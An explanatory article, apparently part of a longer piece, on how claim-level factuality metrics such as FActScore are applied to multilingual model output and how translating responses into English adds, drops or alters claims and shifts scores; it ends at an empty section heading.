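# Translating into English or staying in the original language when checking the claims in multilingual model output

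## How claim-by-claim scoring works and where translation can enter

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write long answers that mix true statements with false ones. To measure an answer's accuracy, researchers usually break it into short statements, compare each one with a trusted text, and report the share that the text supports. They developed this method for English. To score an answer in Korean, Turkish or Bengali, an evaluator has to decide whether to translate it into English first or work in the original language. This choice affects which statements the evaluator checks, which text can serve as evidence, and sometimes the final score.

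The response is the text being evaluated. An atomic claim, which many papers call an atomic fact, is a short statement meant to contain one piece of checkable information.

### Why the unit is a claim

The best-known version of the method is *FActScore*. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked several models for biographies and found that whole sentences were too coarse to mark. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. A marker who can choose only "true" or "false" must mark such a sentence false because of one wrong date. A "partly supported" label helps little, because people disagree about when it applies.

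Smaller units solve that problem but create a lot of work. The average ChatGPT biography contained about 35 claims, and human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated the process. *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) divides the automatic pipeline into four parts: an extractor, an evidence source, a retriever and a verifier.

The extractor splits the text into claims, a step called decomposition. In the original system, the extractor was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. It received one sentence at a time, with some worked examples and a request to break the sentence into independent facts. The boundaries between claims can be unclear even in English, where human experts revising InstructGPT's output split its claims in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. The boundaries are harder to draw when words and scripts differ.

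A claim also has to make sense outside its paragraph. *VERISCORE* (2024) quotes a claim that FActScore's extractor produced from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty: "His notable film credits include The Game." Nobody can check this without knowing who "his" refers to. Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone is called decontextualisation. The original FActScore didn't need this step because every response was a biography of one known person, and the software put that person's name into the verifier's instructions. That method doesn't work for most other kinds of text.

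The evidence source may be one Wikipedia page, all of Wikipedia, or the results of a web search. Min and colleagues stated that a claim is supported or unsupported relative to a chosen source, which is a weaker judgment than true or false. When they searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about obscure people, they found support for three.

An article may be too long to process whole, so a retriever splits it into passages and selects those closest in meaning to the claim (five in FActScore's software). The verifier, another language model, then receives those passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". In some variants, the claim must also pass a second test, in which a separate model hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely that word is, given the source.

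For each model under test, the best of these variants gave an overall score within two percentage points of the human checkers' score, but the verdicts on individual claims were less reliable. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a weaker verifier, but it overestimated the score of some models because most of its mistakes went in the same direction. The weaker verifier came closer to the human scores because its mistakes went in both directions.

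### From verdicts to a score

For a response $y$ and an evidence source $C$, the formula is a plain fraction:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of claims in } y \text{ that } C \text{ supports}}{\text{number of claims in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it doesn't refuse to answer. It measures factual precision, not what a response leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less and sticking to claims it is likely to get right.

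*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source rebuild of the method, restates the definition's three assumptions: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source neither contradicts nor repeats itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions.

An extractor might produce six claims from the response "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry and died in Paris in 1934."

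| Atomic claim | Verdict against English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in physics. | Supported |
| Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. | Supported |
| Marie Curie died in Paris. | Not supported (she died in Passy, in the French Alps) |
| Marie Curie died in 1934. | Supported |

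Five of the six claims are supported, so the score is 83%. Scoring whole sentences instead would give 50%, because one sentence would pass and the other would fail.

Very short responses are a nuisance for a metric of this kind. As Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual hallucination gaps*, point out, a response with a single correct claim would get 100% and beat a far longer one that is 99% accurate. The software that Min (2023) released alongside the paper therefore includes an optional length penalty. If a response has $n$ claims and $n$ is no greater than a threshold $\gamma$, the software multiplies the score by

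$$\exp\left(1 - \frac{\gamma}{n}\right)$$

Above the threshold the multiplier is 1. The default for $\gamma$ is 10, which Min equates with roughly two sentences, and setting it to 0 switches the penalty off. (Chataigner and colleagues print the exponent as $(1-\gamma)/n$. That is a different function: it would cut the score of a ten-claim response to 41% of its value, where Min's code leaves it untouched.)

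With the default setting, the Curie response has a multiplier of 0.51, which lowers its score from 83% to 43%. If the extractor had kept "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim, the response would have five claims, four of them supported. Its raw score would be 80% and its penalised score 29%, even though the text and the verdicts are the same. Anything that changes the number of claims can change the score, and a translator or an extractor working in another language can easily change that number.

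### Why evaluators reached for English

The formula does not depend on English, but much of the original software did. Min's code splits text into sentences with English-language tools and by default uses an April 2023 snapshot of English Wikipedia. Its retriever was an English-only model. Someone scoring Bengali biographies in early 2024 could either replace several components or translate the biographies into English.

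A second reason to translate is that Wikipedia editions differ enormously in size across languages. *Multi-FAct* (Shafayat, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compares how accurate models are in nine languages. If Swahili responses were checked against Swahili Wikipedia and German responses against German Wikipedia, a gap between the scores could come from the difference between the two editions. Checking everything against English Wikipedia holds the evidence constant.

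In experiments reported in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (2023), models also gave more accurate verdicts on claims translated into English than on the same claims in the original language. In one comparison this held for every language except Thai, and in another for every language except Portuguese, Thai and Italian. The experiments used the models of 2023, so they don't show whether the advantage has lasted.

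All three reasons stem from what researchers call a language's resource level, which is how much text in that language is available for training models. Chataigner and colleagues sort languages into high, medium and low by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They classify Spanish and Chinese as high, Persian and Hindi as medium, and Tamil and Swahili as low. Vu and colleagues chose Spanish, Arabic and Bengali to represent the three levels.

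Labels such as "low-resource" are rough. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking dataset for African languages, lists how much text each of its languages has in MADLAD, a multilingual collection of web text. Swahili and Wolof both count as low-resource compared with Spanish, but Swahili has 2,400 megabytes of text, 480 times as much as Wolof's 5. The number of speakers doesn't reliably indicate how much text a language has either. Hausa, with about 77 million speakers, has roughly a quarter as much text as Swahili, although the two have similar numbers of speakers.

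English remains central. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (November 2026) still describes most fact-checking research as limited to English or a few high-resource languages, and it tests translating claims into English as one of its conditions. But the practical obstacles to working in other languages have shrunk. Vu and colleagues switched to a multilingual retriever. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) adapted FActScore to Spanish and Danish by adding Wikipedia articles in those languages and replacing the English tokenizer, which splits text into units a model can process, with a multilingual one.

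### The places where translation can enter

The most obvious place to translate is before decomposition. Shafayat and colleagues had GPT-3.5 translate each biography into English and ran the rest of the pipeline on the translation. *Found in Translation* (2025) uses the same step to test whether a model gives consistent information across languages, so its evidence is the model's own English answer to the same question.

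An evaluator can also split the response into claims in its original language and translate only the claims. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) did this in a small check because its two human annotators spoke neither German nor Hindi. A model translated the claims from German and Hindi biographies into English for them to label. With this method, the translator receives only short, isolated statements, so translation cannot restore what the extractor dropped or got wrong.

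Researchers may translate the evidence instead of the response. Shafayat and colleagues translated Wikipedia articles from eight languages into English to find out whether the translations could replace the English article. Vu and colleagues also translated from English, putting the claims and evidence in the original FActScore data into languages including Arabic, Hindi and Bengali to test how well a multilingual retriever finds the right passages in each.

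The last option is to translate during claim extraction. In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted five extraction methods, including FActScore's, so that a model reads a biography in French, Chinese or Azerbaijani and writes its claims in English. They wanted to find facts missing from English Wikipedia articles about women, and they extracted claims from Wikipedia biographies written by people. The technique can be applied to model responses without modification.

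### One response through three arrangements

Out of these possibilities come three arrangements that evaluators can choose between. Suppose a model, asked in Turkish about the novelist Orhan Pamuk, answers:

*Orhan Pamuk 1952'de İstanbul'da doğdu. 2005'te Nobel Edebiyat Ödülü'nü kazandı.*

The birth details are right. The second sentence puts his Nobel Prize in Literature in 2005, and he won it in 2006.

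In a **translate-first pipeline**, a translator turns the whole response into English: "Orhan Pamuk was born in Istanbul in 1952. He won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2005." The extractor reads this text and writes four claims: that Pamuk was born in Istanbul, that he was born in 1952, that he won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and that he won it in 2005. The retriever searches English evidence, and the verifier rejects the last claim. Only the translator handles Turkish. It also adds the word "he", which the original lacks because a Turkish sentence doesn't need a separate subject.

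In a **native-language pipeline**, decomposition and verification both happen in Turkish. The extractor writes:

- *Orhan Pamuk İstanbul'da doğdu.*
- *Orhan Pamuk 1952'de doğdu.*
- *Orhan Pamuk Nobel Edebiyat Ödülü'nü kazandı.*
- *Orhan Pamuk Nobel Edebiyat Ödülü'nü 2005'te kazandı.*

To make the last two claims stand alone, the extractor had to work out that the unnamed winner is Pamuk. The usual evidence is the Turkish Wikipedia article, so the extractor, the retriever and the verifier must all handle Turkish. But the language of the evidence can be chosen separately. An evaluator with a capable multilingual verifier could check these Turkish claims against English pages, and Vu and colleagues had native speakers label claims against Wikipedia in both the claims' own language and English. Chataigner and colleagues compared native-language and translate-first set-ups in their study of 19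 languages.

With **direct English extraction**, the extractor reads the two Turkish sentences and writes the four English claims itself. The full response is never translated into English, so a single model has to interpret the Turkish, resolve the missing subject, choose the English wording and decide where one claim ends and the next begins. The remaining steps are the same as in the translate-first pipeline, with English evidence and a verifier that sees only English.

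On this response all three arrangements should reach the same result, three supported claims out of four, or 75% before any length penalty.

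## Translating the whole response first, and how that was tested

Any competent translator would get the two-sentence Pamuk answer right, but a model-written biography can contain dozens of claims, and a translator could get any of them wrong. Shafayat and colleagues built Multi-FAct, a pipeline that translates the whole response first. They then measured how much the translation step changed its scores.

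### The pipeline from prompt to score

Shafayat and colleagues chose national leaders as their subjects because most languages have plenty of text about them. They took the 20 most populous countries in each of four regions (Africa, Asia, Europe, and the Americas together with Australia and New Zealand) and looked up who led each one in 2015, which gave them 80 people. The nine languages were English, German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Swahili, Chinese, Korean and Bengali.

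GPT-4 translated the prompt "Write a biography of [name]" into each language. Native speakers checked the prompts and the spelling of the names. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then each wrote 720 biographies, one per person in each language.

GPT-3.5 translated the non-English biographies into English, and all later steps were in English. Mistral 7B, a small open model, split each translation into atomic claims and checked each claim against passages from the person's English Wikipedia article. A second verifier, NPM, applied FActScore's hidden-word test and passed a claim if its words were likely enough on average (the threshold was 0.3). A claim counted as supported only if both verifiers passed it.

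Shafayat and colleagues chose English because the Wikipedia editions are so uneven and because the retriever and NPM were built mainly for English. The design depends on their stated assumption that translating a text should not change the factual knowledge in it. If so, a biography should get the same score before and after translation, which they could test.

### The round-trip test

The obvious test would be to have people label claims in Korean or Bengali biographies and compare their scores with the pipeline's. But human labelling is slow and expensive, and Min and colleagues had already published labelled biographies in English. Shafayat and colleagues found a way to reuse those labels:

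1. They took English biographies by ChatGPT whose claims human annotators had already marked as supported or unsupported.
2. GPT-4 translated each biography into the eight other languages.
3. They fed these translations to the pipeline as if a model had written them in Korean, Swahili and so on. GPT-3.5 translated them back into English, and Mistral 7B and NPM did the rest.
4. They compared the pipeline's score for each biography with the score from the original human labels.

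GPT-4 translated the text out of English because earlier research had rated it a good translator, and native speakers of some of the languages agreed. GPT-3.5 translated it back because the real pipeline used GPT-3.5 to save money.

The pipeline's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on the language. The mean error, defined as the human score minus the automatic score, ranged from −0.015 to +0.040. At worst, the pipeline scored the biographies four percentage points too low on average.

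The human score isn't the only useful yardstick. The pipeline makes mistakes on English text too, so the effect of translation is better measured against the same pipeline's score for the untranslated originals. An earlier version of the paper, which tested only four languages, printed the average scores that this comparison needs:

| Text given to the pipeline | Average score | Error (human minus automatic) | Change from untranslated English |
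|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 0.637 | −0.011 | – |
| French translation | 0.638 | −0.012 | +0.001 |
| Korean translation | 0.625 | +0.001 | −0.012 |
| Swahili translation | 0.654 | −0.028 | +0.017 |
| Bengali translation | 0.600 | +0.026 | −0.037 |

The human labels gave an average of 0.626. The Korean score was within 0.001 of that, but only because a slight loss in translation offset the pipeline's tendency to score slightly too high. Round-trip translation lowered the Bengali score by nearly four points. That is a small loss for telling a good model from a bad one, but it is about as large as the gap between GPT-4's English and Bengali biographies in the same version of the paper (0.615 against 0.582).

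### How precise the result is

Min and colleagues sampled 183 people, and ChatGPT answered for 85.8% of them, giving 157 labelled ChatGPT biographies. Shafayat and colleagues first checked their English pipeline on 44 of these. They probably used the same 44 for the round trip, since the English row in the round-trip results has the same mean error (−0.014) and standard deviation (0.13) as the first check.

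If so, the standard error of each mean is

$$\frac{0.13}{\sqrt{44}} \approx 0.02$$

An error of +0.040 is then about two standard errors from zero, and most of the smaller errors are indistinguishable from zero. Differences between languages are somewhat more precise than the standard error suggests, because every language starts from the same biographies. With all 157 biographies, the standard error would be about 0.01. With 44, a measured correlation of 0.82 is compatible with a true value from about 0.7 to 0.9, so the difference between 0.80 and 0.84 is too small to rank one language above another.

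The standard deviation matters more for scoring a single response. With an average error of zero and a standard deviation of 0.13, the pipeline is often more than ten points off on an individual biography, both in English and after translation. Shafayat and colleagues warn against treating a 5% difference between two leaders' biographies as meaningful, and report only averages over many people.

A correlation above 0.8 also depends on what is in the sample. The labelled biographies cover both famous and very obscure people, and ChatGPT does far better on the famous ones, so the human scores vary a lot (standard deviation 0.24). A pipeline can reach a high correlation on such a mixture just by separating good biographies from terrible ones. National leaders are a more uniform group, and the scores of GPT-4's English biographies of them had a standard deviation of only 0.09. I expect a lower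 correlation there, whatever the language.

### Two verifiers with offsetting errors

The near-zero average error comes less from translation than from how the pipeline combines its verifiers. When Shafayat and colleagues ran each verifier alone, the mean errors were −0.169 and −0.121, because each accepted far too many claims. Combined, the two verifiers had a mean error of 0.004.

The trivial baselines in that comparison imply a human average of about 58.9%, so the verifiers accepted roughly 76% and 71% of claims when they worked alone. Requiring both to accept a claim could have produced any share from 47% to 71%, depending on how often they accept the same claims. The actual share was 58.5%, almost exactly the human average. Shafayat and colleagues credit their accuracy partly to better tuning, and the NPM threshold is one of the settings that affect this share. If they tuned it on the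 same labelled biographies, some of the agreement with the human average is a result of that tuning.

This kind of balance can fail on other text. Min and colleagues combined a different model with NPM and got a score of 58.7% for ChatGPT's English biographies, close to the human score of 58.3%. For English biographies from PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before it answers, each verifier alone came within two points of the human score of 71.5%, but the combination gave 61.6%. Both verifiers were already about right, so requiring them to agree rejected claims that should have passed. The round-trip test used only ChatGPT's English biographies, and those a model writes in Bengali or Arabic may differ from them at least as much as PerplexityAI's do.

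### Errors that a total can hide

Even if the two scores match exactly, the translation may have changed some of the claims. Suppose a biography has 20 claims, of which Wikipedia supports 12. The translator gets a correct birth year wrong, so one supported claim becomes unsupported. It also turns "chief prosecutor", which was false, into "lawyer", which is true. The score is still 12 out of 20, although the translation changed two claims.

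The correlation can't detect these errors, because they cancel out within a single biography before the scores are compared. Detecting them would require matching claims before and after translation. The human labels can't simply carry over, because the extractor splits the translated text again and may divide it into claims differently.

The comparison with Google Translate shows that an overall score can understate a fault any reader would notice at once. Shafayat and colleagues rejected Google Translate after reading its output because it didn't keep a person's gender consistent through a text, so the same leader could be "he" in one sentence and "she" in another. Many of the source sentences don't specify a gender, so the translator has to supply one. Yet the mean error was only 0.038 with Google Translate, compared with 0.004 with GPT-3.5. Google Translate's error was largest for Chinese,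 at 0.088 compared with 0.029 for GPT-3.5, so the pipeline scored the Chinese biographies it translated almost nine points too low.

The direction makes sense, since a claim with the wrong pronoun can fail a check that the original would have passed. But a verifier may also ignore the pronoun and approve the claim because the date or office is right, which leaves the score unchanged even though the claim is wrong.

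### Texts that began in English

The larger weakness of the round trip is that every Korean or Bengali text in it was translated from fluent English, and translations tend to keep some of the structure of their source. If an English sentence begins "She studied law", GPT-4 may keep the pronoun in Korean, where a Korean writer would leave the subject out. That makes the sentence easier for GPT-3.5 to translate back into English. With text originally written in Korean, GPT-3.5 would have to work out who studied law.

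The test was harsher than real use in one respect, because each text went through two translations and any error by GPT-4 counted against the pipeline. That doesn't make up for the missing features, since translating an easy sentence twice can still introduce fewer errors than translating a hard one once.

The biographies in the main experiment were also messier than the labelled English biographies used in the test. Shafayat and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 struggled to write coherent Bengali. When asked in Korean about some leaders, GPT-4 replied that no famous person had that name and supplied a biography template. When asked in Chinese about Ollanta Humala, a former president of Peru, it described an archaeological site with a similar name. A translator may well tidy up text like this. The labelled biographies contain no garbled Bengali, so the round-trip test doesn't measure how often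 translators do this.

The biographies also differ in length. ChatGPT's English biographies average about 35 claims, so one changed verdict moves a score by about three points. GPT-4's Bengali biographies are short, and in a response with ten claims, one changed verdict moves the score by ten points.

Vu and colleagues avoided the problem by building a dataset from texts that multilingual models had generated. They concluded that no model they tried gave reliable FActScores across high-, medium- and low-resource languages. Their result covers the whole scoring process, not translation alone, but it is a reason not to assume that the round-trip figures apply to native text.

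### How later systems were checked

Chataigner and colleagues applied the translate-first approach to more languages later in 2024. They generated biographies of 485 people in 19 languages with six open models, translated them with GPT-4, and used a later release of Mistral 7B to split out the claims and verify them against English Wikipedia. They considered this their most suitable set-up because the prompts could stay in the original language.

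They validated the verifier on the same English human labels. Adding NPM, which had improved the average in Multi-FAct, raised the error rate from 0.11 to 0.12 for ChatGPT's biographies and from 0.11 to 0.17 for PerplexityAI's, so they dropped it. They also scored English Wikipedia summaries against themselves, where every claim should pass, and scores were typically between 90% and 100%. None of this tests the translation, and Chataigner and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's translations could add variability. They call for a human benchmark in multiple languages.

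Something close to such a benchmark exists for a related task. *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to a competition whose organisers had people mark the false words in model answers in fourteen languages. The models wrote the answers directly in each language, with no English original. The system has GPT-4o extract the claims and write them in English in one step, without translating the whole answer, and then searches English Wikipedia for evidence. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each word of the original answer is to be false.

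The entry also includes a model based on BERT (an older and much smaller language model), trained on labelled examples to recognise typical hallucinations without looking anything up. The combined system's overlap with the human markings ranged from 0.37 in Spanish to 0.68 in Italian, with English at 0.52, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The best competing systems' scores varied similarly, so some languages were probably harder than others. The evidence-checking component alone usually did worse than the BERT component, so the good overall results are weak evidence about whether going through English works.

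Song and colleagues came closer to a claim-by-claim check. Native speakers of French, Chinese and Azerbaijani corrected and completed a model's draft list of English claims for each of 100 Wikipedia sentences in their language. Three people worked independently on each sentence, and their lists agreed closely. The corrected lists served as the standard for judging automatic extractors. The texts were human-written, and starting from a model's draft may have biased the annotators towards the model's way of splitting sentences into claims. Still, the same procedure would work for a translate-first pipeline, with a bilingual reader comparing the English claims with the original response and marking anything missing or changed.

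There is some evidence that native speakers who can see the original response would find things to correct in labels based on an English translation. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), which studies whether models contradict or go along with users' false statements, calls translating into English first a popular strategy for labelling text with language models. For validation, two native speakers of each language reviewed translation-based labels alongside the original responses, and they sometimes changed the labels.

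## How translation adds, removes and alters claims

A translation affects a response's score only through the claims that the extractor writes from it, so clumsy phrasing that leaves every claim intact doesn't change the score. A dropped "not", however, can reverse a verdict. Translators already have categories for errors of meaning. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professionals mark additions, omissions and mistranslations in machine-translated test questions. The professionals also marked under-translation, where the wording becomes too vague, and over-translation, where it gains detail that the original doesn't justify.

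Scoring needs a slightly different list, based on what translation does to the claims. Suppose a model writes a Swahili biography of Wangari Maathai, the Kenyan environmentalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2004. The middle column below gives what the Swahili means, and the last column gives a faulty English translation.

| Effect on the claims | Sense of the original | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
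| Claim lost | She was born in Nyeri and studied in Kansas. | She was born in Nyeri. |
| Claim added | She founded the Green Belt Movement. | She founded the Green Belt Movement in 1977. |
| Number altered | She planted seven trees in Nairobi. | She planted seventeen trees in Nairobi. |
| Date altered | She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2004. | She won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2014. |
| Name altered | She studied at the University of Pittsburgh. | She studied at the University of Petersburg. |
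| Negation lost | She did not win a seat in parliament in 1997. | She won a seat in parliament in 1997. |
| Scope altered | She was the first woman in East and Central Africa to earn a doctorate. | She was the first woman in Africa to earn a doctorate. |
| Hedge lost | The movement has planted an estimated 51 million trees. | The movement has planted 51 million trees. |
| Two claims merged | She entered parliament in 2002. She became an assistant minister in 2003. | After entering parliament in 2002, she became an assistant minister in 2003. |
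| One claim split | She taught veterinary anatomy in Nairobi. | She was a lecturer. She taught veterinary anatomy in Nairobi. |

The added date is correct, so the response gets credit for a fact that appears only in the translation. The merged and split sentences contain no false information, but an extractor that follows sentence structure may count one claim fewer after a merge or one more after a split.

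Hedges complicate checking because the verdict depends on how strictly the verifier reads them. If a translation drops "an estimated", the verifier must decide whether a source that gives an estimate supports the unhedged claim. Models can also add hedges. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a catalogue of ways language models depart from a document they are supposed to restate, describes outputs that weaken "confirmed" to "claims". Song and colleagues found that hedges are rare in Wikipedia biographies, though a chatbot's answer about an obscure person may contain more.

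Under-translation, which drops detail, tends to raise the score, and over-translation, which adds detail, tends to lower it. Any source that supports "born in March 1921" also supports "born in 1921". If a translator drops the month, a careful verifier's verdict can therefore change only from unsupported to supported, and if the translator invents a month, it can change only from supported to unsupported.

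### The effect on the score

Suppose a perfect translation would give $n$ claims, of which the evidence supports $s$. The actual translation loses $d$ claims, including $d_s$ supported ones, and adds $a$ claims, including $a_s$ supported ones. Among the claims that remain, it turns $m$ from supported to unsupported and $r$ from unsupported to supported. The new score is

$$f' = \frac{s - d_s + a_s - m + r}{n - d + a}$$

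A response with 40 claims, 28 of them supported, scores 0.70. If the translator drops four claims, one of them supported, adds two unsupported claims, and changes two supported claims so that they are no longer supported, the translation has 25 supported claims out of 38 and scores 0.66.

Now suppose the translator drops ten claims from the same response, five of them supported, and alters two other supported claims so that they are no longer supported. That leaves 21 supported claims out of 30, so the score is still 0.70, even though twelve of the 40 original claims have disappeared or changed, twice as many as in the first case.

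Writing $f = s/n$ for the original score and rearranging the formula shows why:

$$f' - f = \frac{(f d - d_s) + (a_s - f a) + (r - m)}{n - d + a}$$

The first bracket compares the share of lost claims that were supported with the share in the whole response. At a score of 0.70, ten typical claims would include seven supported ones. Only five of the ten claims that the translator dropped were supported, so dropping them raises the score by exactly as much as the two damaged claims lower it. If a translator dropped claims at random, the first bracket would average zero, and even heavy omission would barely change the average score. The second bracket makes the same comparison for added claims.

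A translator is probably more likely to omit an unusual name, a minor office or a long list of awards than a country of birth. Models tend to make more mistakes on such obscure details, so omitting them would raise the score.

The same formula applies when translation merges or splits claims. Merging two claims reduces the total by one, and it also reduces the number of supported claims by one unless both originals were unsupported. If two supported claims merge in the 40-claim response, the score falls from 0.70 to 27/39, or 0.69. If one supported claim splits into two supported claims, the score rises to 29/41, or 0.71.

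In a short response, the optional length penalty can lower the final score even when translation raises the raw score. If seven of ten claims are supported and the translator drops one supported and one unsupported claim, the raw score rises from 0.70 to 0.75, but the default penalty cuts the final score to 0.58.

### Translators that correct the response

A translator can turn a false claim into a true one by correcting the original's mistake. In the Turkish answer about Orhan Pamuk, the model gave 2005 as the year of his Nobel Prize. A translation model trained on plenty of text about Pamuk might write 2006, the correct year. All four claims in the English version would then be supported, and the score would be 100% instead of 75%, even though readers of the Turkish answer would still see the wrong year.

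This behaviour is useful in other settings. *LLMs Are Zero-Shot Context-Aware Simultaneous Translators* (2024) tested Llama 3, an open language model, on automatic transcripts of English talks. One transcript contained "his bala" where the speaker had said "Hezbollah", and Llama 3 used the right name in its German translation. NLLB-200, a model built only for translation, kept the meaningless words. Subtitle readers would prefer Llama 3's version, but an evaluator measuring accuracy needs the translation to keep the mistake.

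Related tasks give more reason for concern. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), an instruction told Mistral 7B that Li Wei lived in Russia and asked who lived there. The model rejected the premise because the name was Chinese. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* also describes models restating a document and then appending a correction of their own. These are not translation tasks, and none of these three works counts how often a translator corrects the facts in a biography. The size of the effect is unknown, but its direction is clear. If a translator corrects a share $c$ of the false claims and changes nothing else, the score becomes

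$$f' = f + c(1 - f)$$

With $c = 0.25$, a model with a true score of 0.70 gets 0.775, and a model with a true score of 0.40 gets 0.55. The weaker model gains more because it has more false claims for translation to correct, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 22.5.

The share probably varies between pairs of models. A strong model translating a weak model's answers could detect many mistakes, while a model translating its own answers probably repeats many of its errors. A translator is also likely to correct more in biographies of famous people, whose details appear more often in its training data.

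An evaluator can tell the translator not to correct false claims. In an experiment on turning structured data into sentences, *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) added an instruction to express every input exactly as given, even if it seemed false, and not to replace it with known facts. A translation prompt could include the same instruction. To check whether it works, an evaluator could plant known errors in a set of biographies and count how many remain after translation.

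### What studies of translated text have found

Most of the measured errors come from test questions that people or machines translated from English. A translate-first pipeline translates into English, so these figures are a better guide to the kinds of error to expect than to how often they will occur.

Even professional human translators alter claims. MGSM is a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, noticed that strong models did worse in French and German than in English and looked for faults in the questions. In the German version they found these changes:

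- A question about how many girls were *not* in the scouts had become a question about how many were.
- An instruction to round prices to the nearest dollar had become an instruction to round them up.
- An orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon now cost "5 times less".
- A discount on every second glass now applied to each additional glass.
- Tuesday had become Thursday.

A translation error can give a verifier a different claim to check. When most strong models failed a translated question, Peter and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again and checked whether models could now solve it. They also clarified 22 of the English originals. With the repaired questions, GPT-5's accuracy in German rose from 93.6% to 99.6%. Its accuracy in English rose by two points, so about four of the six points in German probably came from fixing the translation. Accuracy in French rose by more than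 18 points, but over half of that came from fixing software that had misinterpreted French number formatting in the answers.

The search could find only errors that made models fail. One question said "Thursday" where it should have said "Tuesday", but the models corrected for this and answered correctly, so the error was found only when a person read the question. A factuality score also misses translation errors that don't change whether claims are judged correct.

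Machine translations contain more errors, although estimates of the number depend heavily on the annotator. Thellmann and colleagues studied English test questions that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. In one Danish question, a shorter stopping distance became a shorter stopping time, and in a Slovenian question, feet became metres. For 63% of the model answers analysed, GPT-5.2, the automatic annotator that agreed best with the professional translators, marked at least one error in the translated question. After adjusting for whether the model could solve the English original, accuracy was about seven points lower when the translation had a marked error.

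That 63% is a rough figure. GPT-5.2 located only 44% of the passages that the professionals had marked, and five automatic annotators agreed barely more than chance on whether a translation contained any error. Still, by the labels of all five, accuracy was between five and eight points lower when the translation contained errors.

Thellmann and colleagues also estimated how the models would have ranked without translation errors, and the order hardly changed. This is limited evidence that rankings would hold up in a translate-first pipeline, because every model in the study answered the same translated questions and so faced the same errors. A translate-first pipeline translates each model's response separately, so a model that writes garbled or unusual Bengali may lose more claims than one that writes simply.

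Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, audited translations for missing structure as well as meaning. Their benchmark mixes languages within one question: a system might have to answer in Portuguese using a Swedish paragraph and a Dutch one. The original English dataset identifies the supporting evidence by sentence number, so a translator that drops or merges a sentence can leave the label pointing at the wrong text. The audit distinguishes five things that a translation has to preserve or get right:

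1. the meaning of the text
2. the relation between question and answer, including whether a yes remains a yes
3. names, dates, quantities and the direction of comparisons
4. the number and order of sentences
5. the intended language and script

Only the fourth is easy to count automatically. Of 73,700 paragraphs in the validation set, only 424, or about one in 170, had a different number of sentences after GPT-4o mini translated them. The number fell in 418 paragraphs and rose in six, which suggests that this translator dropped or merged material far more often than it added or split it. The count misses anything lost from within a sentence. Structural faults again had little effect on the systems' average scores, which moved by at most about half a point when every affected question was left out.

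Omissions were also the most common major errors in *From Outliers to Errors* (2026), an audit of English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Of 169 major errors, 52 were omissions or truncations and 35 were mistranslated doctrinal terms. But 48 of the 52 came from a single model, Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro's most common major error was confusing who did what to whom, and GPT-5.5 made only nine major errors. The audit concentrated on translations that had already looked unusual, so the counts don't give a general error rate. They do show that changing the translator can change the kind of errors as well as the number.

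Added content is a bigger risk in languages with very little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined language models translating into English. For Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, some output was unrelated to the source. Other output translated the sentence and then added invented material. These additions are harder to spot, because a reader who checks whether the original claims are present will find those claims.

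Translators can also add claims by repeating themselves. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports many translations that loop through the same phrase, and describes a simple detector that flags a translation if its most frequent phrase occurs far more often than any phrase in the source. In an experiment by Song and colleagues, a model used a translated Azerbaijani biography to expand the English article on the singer Aygün Kazimova. Its output ran to 6,384 words and kept repeating that she had won the same award in one country after another. The extractor found 536 claims in it, and the evidence supported only one of them. A translator that looped in this way could greatly lower the score of an accurate response.

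The same study of hallucinated translations found that an evaluator can't use one list of problem sentences for every language. Of 2,178 English sentences that triggered hallucinations when translated into Chinese, at most 19 did so when translated into any one of the other languages tested.

Concern about invented details has influenced which translator researchers choose. *Poly-FEVER* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate to translate tens of thousands of English claims, each already labelled true or false, into ten languages. It chose Google Translate partly because language models "may introduce fabricated details when translating factual claims", though it doesn't report how often this happens. The risk was serious because an added or corrected detail could make a label wrong. Shafayat and colleagues rejected Google Translate because it handled gender inconsistently.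 A translator that follows each sentence closely has less room to add details, but it also makes less use of the surrounding text to work out who a sentence is about.

### Checking a translation by its claims

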